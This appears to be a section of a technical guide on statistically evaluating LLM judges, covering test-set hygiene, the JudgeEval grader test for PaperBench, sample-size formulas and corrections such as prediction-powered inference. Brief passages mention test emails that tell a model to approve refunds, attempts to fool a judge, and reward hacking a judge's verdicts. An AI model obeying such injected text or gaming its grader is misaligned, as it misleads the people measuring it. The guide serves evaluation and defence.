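The final score has to come from emails the company hasn't used to choose or adjust a version. Suppose it tries 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 100 drafts. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, so if the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% by luck. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even glancing at the disagreements and adjusting the instructions inflates the score. The company should split the data by email, so that drafts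 for the same email never appear in both sets.

A final set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites guidance from LangChain and Microsoft that recommends rerunning a judge on the same human-labeled data whenever the judge changes. This makes versions easy to compare, but a team that keeps whichever version scores best is tuning on its final set. The team can keep the old set to spot sudden drops in performance and label a new one for important decisions.

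Known failures belong in a third set. For the rail company, these might include past replies that led to complaints, friendly drafts with the wrong refund, drafts that only promise a later answer, and emails that instruct the model to approve a refund. The company chooses how many of each to include, so an average over these and the random drafts would be meaningless. Each failure also needs many variants, because a judge that rejects all 60 variants of one failure could still accept almost 5% of such variants in general.

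### JudgeEval: testing a grader of research code

OpenAI built a test set of this kind, JudgeEval, to test the judge that grades attempts at *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. PaperBench uses a judge because the papers' rubrics contain 8,316 separate requirements in total, and an expert can need tens of hours to grade one attempt.

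JudgeEval contains partial reproductions of five papers, some written from scratch and others adapted from the original code. People graded each reproduction against its paper's rubric, and their grades are treated as correct. The table gives the average F1 score of judges built on different models and the cost of grading one paper.

| Model used as judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | $0 |
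| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The researchers used the test to choose a model, and they picked o3-mini. It did almost as well as o1 for less than a tenth of the cost. A human expert would cost an estimated $1,200.

The PaperBench judge, o3-mini, is less accurate than its average suggests on the requirements that decide most of the agents' scores, which are those about whether the code was written correctly. Its F1 was 0.72 on these, compared with 0.82 on requirements about running the experiments and 0.94 on those about matching the paper's results. Agents earn nearly all their credit on the code requirements. The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 35.4% on them and less than 2% on each of the other two types.

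Five papers is also a small sample, even with hundreds of requirements each, because a judge that misunderstands a paper may get many of its requirements wrong. JudgeEval doesn't include attempts designed to fool the judge, which Starace and colleagues leave to future work. A developer would need to test the judge on such attempts before training an agent on its verdicts.

### How many emails are enough?

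The company wants to detect a difference of three points, say 83% accuracy against 80%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each judge gets its own random set of emails, each needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

items, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen false alarm rate and power. The result is 7.85 × 0.301 / 0.0009, or about 2,600 drafts per judge.

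It is much more efficient to give both judges the same drafts, because the difficulty of each draft then affects both. What matters is the share of drafts D on which one judge is right and the other wrong:

n = 7.85 × D / (p₁ − p₂)².

If D is 10%, the company needs about 870 drafts. Only the better judge would be right on about 6.5% of them, and only the worse judge on about 3.5%. The table gives the number of drafts for other cases.

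| Accuracies | Separate sets, per judge | Same set, D = 10% | Same set, D = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% and 80% | 2,600 | 870 | 1,740 |
| 85% and 80% | 900 | 310 | 630 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 | 80 | 160 |

The company can measure D without any labels. When each verdict is either "accept" or "reject", exactly one judge is right whenever the two disagree, so the experts can find the better judge by labeling only the disagreements, about 87 of the 870 drafts. They still need to label a random sample of the other drafts to find out how accurate either judge is, because both judges can be wrong when they agree.

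These numbers assume one draft per email. Drafts for the same email share its difficulties, so eight of them carry less information than eight drafts for different emails. If r is the correlation between the results for two drafts of the same email, eight drafts are worth

8 / (1 + 7r)

independent ones. This is 4.7 for r = 0.1 and 1.8 for r = 0.5. To match 870 independent drafts, the company would need about 185 emails with eight drafts each in the first case and 490 in the second.

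A test set can be too small to show which prompt is best. In an example from Arawjo, a small language model sorted support tickets into categories using eight versions of a prompt, and its results on 120 labeled tickets showed which version was best. A developer who tested the versions on 20 random tickets and picked the one with the highest score would have chosen a worse version 43% of the time. A careful statistical test ruled out even the worst version in only 3% of 20-ticket samples, compared with 97% of 80-ticket samples.

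### Correcting a judge's average with a few human labels

After training, the company also wants to know what share of the new policy's drafts are acceptable. A judge can grade thousands of them, but its mistakes carry over into the average. In a simulated example from Arawjo, a developer adds instructions that make a model's writing plainer and shorter. The judge favors long answers, so its average score falls by 0.08 points on a 25-point scale, although the true improvement is 1.5 points. Correcting the estimate with expert grades for just 15 items per version gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

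The judge in this example agreed closely with the human grades, with an agreement score of 0.83 out of 1. But in Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected judges produced false findings most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because when a judge has little random error, its remaining bias looks like a real effect. High agreement therefore doesn't justify skipping the correction.

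For verdicts of "accept" or "reject", Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening. If the judge accepts a share p of all drafts and a share f of the bad ones, the true share of good drafts is

θ = (p − f) / J,

where J is 1 minus the false positive and false negative rates, as in the tests of verifiers. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones, so J is 0.6. If it accepts 60% of all drafts, the true share of good drafts is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6, or 50%.

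The company has to estimate both error rates from labeled drafts, and dividing by J magnifies any uncertainty in them. In one example, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge in that example accepts 30% of the answers, the same share it would accept if every answer were wrong. When half of the drafts are good, an interval that narrow takes about 640 labels with the same judge.

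Prediction-powered inference uses the labels more efficiently. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labeled sample with predictions on a large unlabeled one. The estimate starts from the experts' average on the labeled drafts and adjusts it:

estimate = expert average + λ × (judge's average on all drafts − judge's average on the labeled drafts).

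Suppose the experts accept 55% of the labeled drafts, and the judge accepts 64% of those but 60% of all drafts. The labeled drafts were probably a little better than the full set, so the method lowers the experts' figure by a fraction λ of the judge's 4-point difference. It chooses λ from the data, close to 0 for a useless judge and close to 1 for an excellent one. With λ = 0.625, the estimate is 55 + 0.625 × (60 − 64), or 52.5%.

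The next table shows how many expert labels are needed to estimate the share of good drafts to within 5 percentage points, assuming half of the drafts are good and the judge has graded a very large number of drafts.

| Method | Judge accepts 90% of good, 30% of bad | Judge accepts 95% of good, 5% of bad |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 380 | 380 |
| Correction from error rates | 640 | 90 |
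| Prediction-powered inference | 240 | 70 |

With the weaker judge, correcting from error rates takes more labels than ignoring the judge altogether. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of ordinary labels that n labels are worth with prediction-powered inference:

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where N is the number of drafts the judge has graded and ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. With ρ² = 0.4, 50 labels among 1,000 drafts are worth about 81. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each version being compared, and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2.

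Both methods need labels that represent the judge's mistakes fairly. For prediction-powered inference, the company has to choose the drafts at random. It can't reuse the labels from drafts where the two judges disagreed, or from the set of known failures, because the judge makes more mistakes than usual on those drafts.

### Label new drafts when the policy changes

Unlike prediction-powered inference, correcting from error rates lets the company measure the judge's error rates once and use them for every later policy. This works if the judge is equally accurate on good drafts from every policy, and equally accurate on bad drafts from every policy. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction then stays valid even if the share of good drafts changes.

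Fiedler, who works at the job site Indeed, tested this assumption on exam questions from MMLU-Pro. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Mistral Large, the judge, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw averages | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
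| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates produced a worse estimate than applying no correction and gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the lead. Fiedler advises developers to report J for each model and the difference between the two values, and to make weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large.

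The policies before and after training are also two different models. Among bad drafts, training on the judge's verdicts favors the ones the judge accepts, so the judge's false positive rate is likely to rise. If the company corrected the trained policy's score with error rates measured on the original policy's drafts, it could mistake reward hacking for improvement. It needs new labels for a random sample of the trained policy's drafts.

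The company can also use this sample to refresh the test set. The experts may find new kinds of mistakes in it and have to revise their criteria, as Shankar and colleagues expect whenever a model's outputs change. If the company keeps the old emails and adds new ones, it can see whether the judge has become less accurate on the new policy's drafts or whether customers have started asking harder questions. Frick and colleagues can similarly collect new votes from Chatbot Arena at any time, which limits the damage if the old ones have leaked into training data.

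### What existing tools supply

Practitioners can use software for much of the routine work. Promptfoo, a tool for testing prompts, lets a developer write a rubric in a settings file and have a language model apply it. According to Arawjo, neither promptfoo nor Weave, a similar product from Weights & Biases, gave any measure of uncertainty as of September 2026. Frick and colleagues have published the code and data for PPE, and Lee and colleagues offer a short Python program for their correction.

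The inventors of prediction-powered inference provide a package, ppi_py, that handles averages, quantiles and regressions but has no tests for comparing two systems on the same items. Arawjo's package, evalstats, adds such tests. It reads a spreadsheet of results, picks random items for people to label, measures how well the judge agrees with their labels, and corrects the comparison. It requires at least 50 judged items and 15 labels, and it can't yet combine the correction with repeated runs of the same test.
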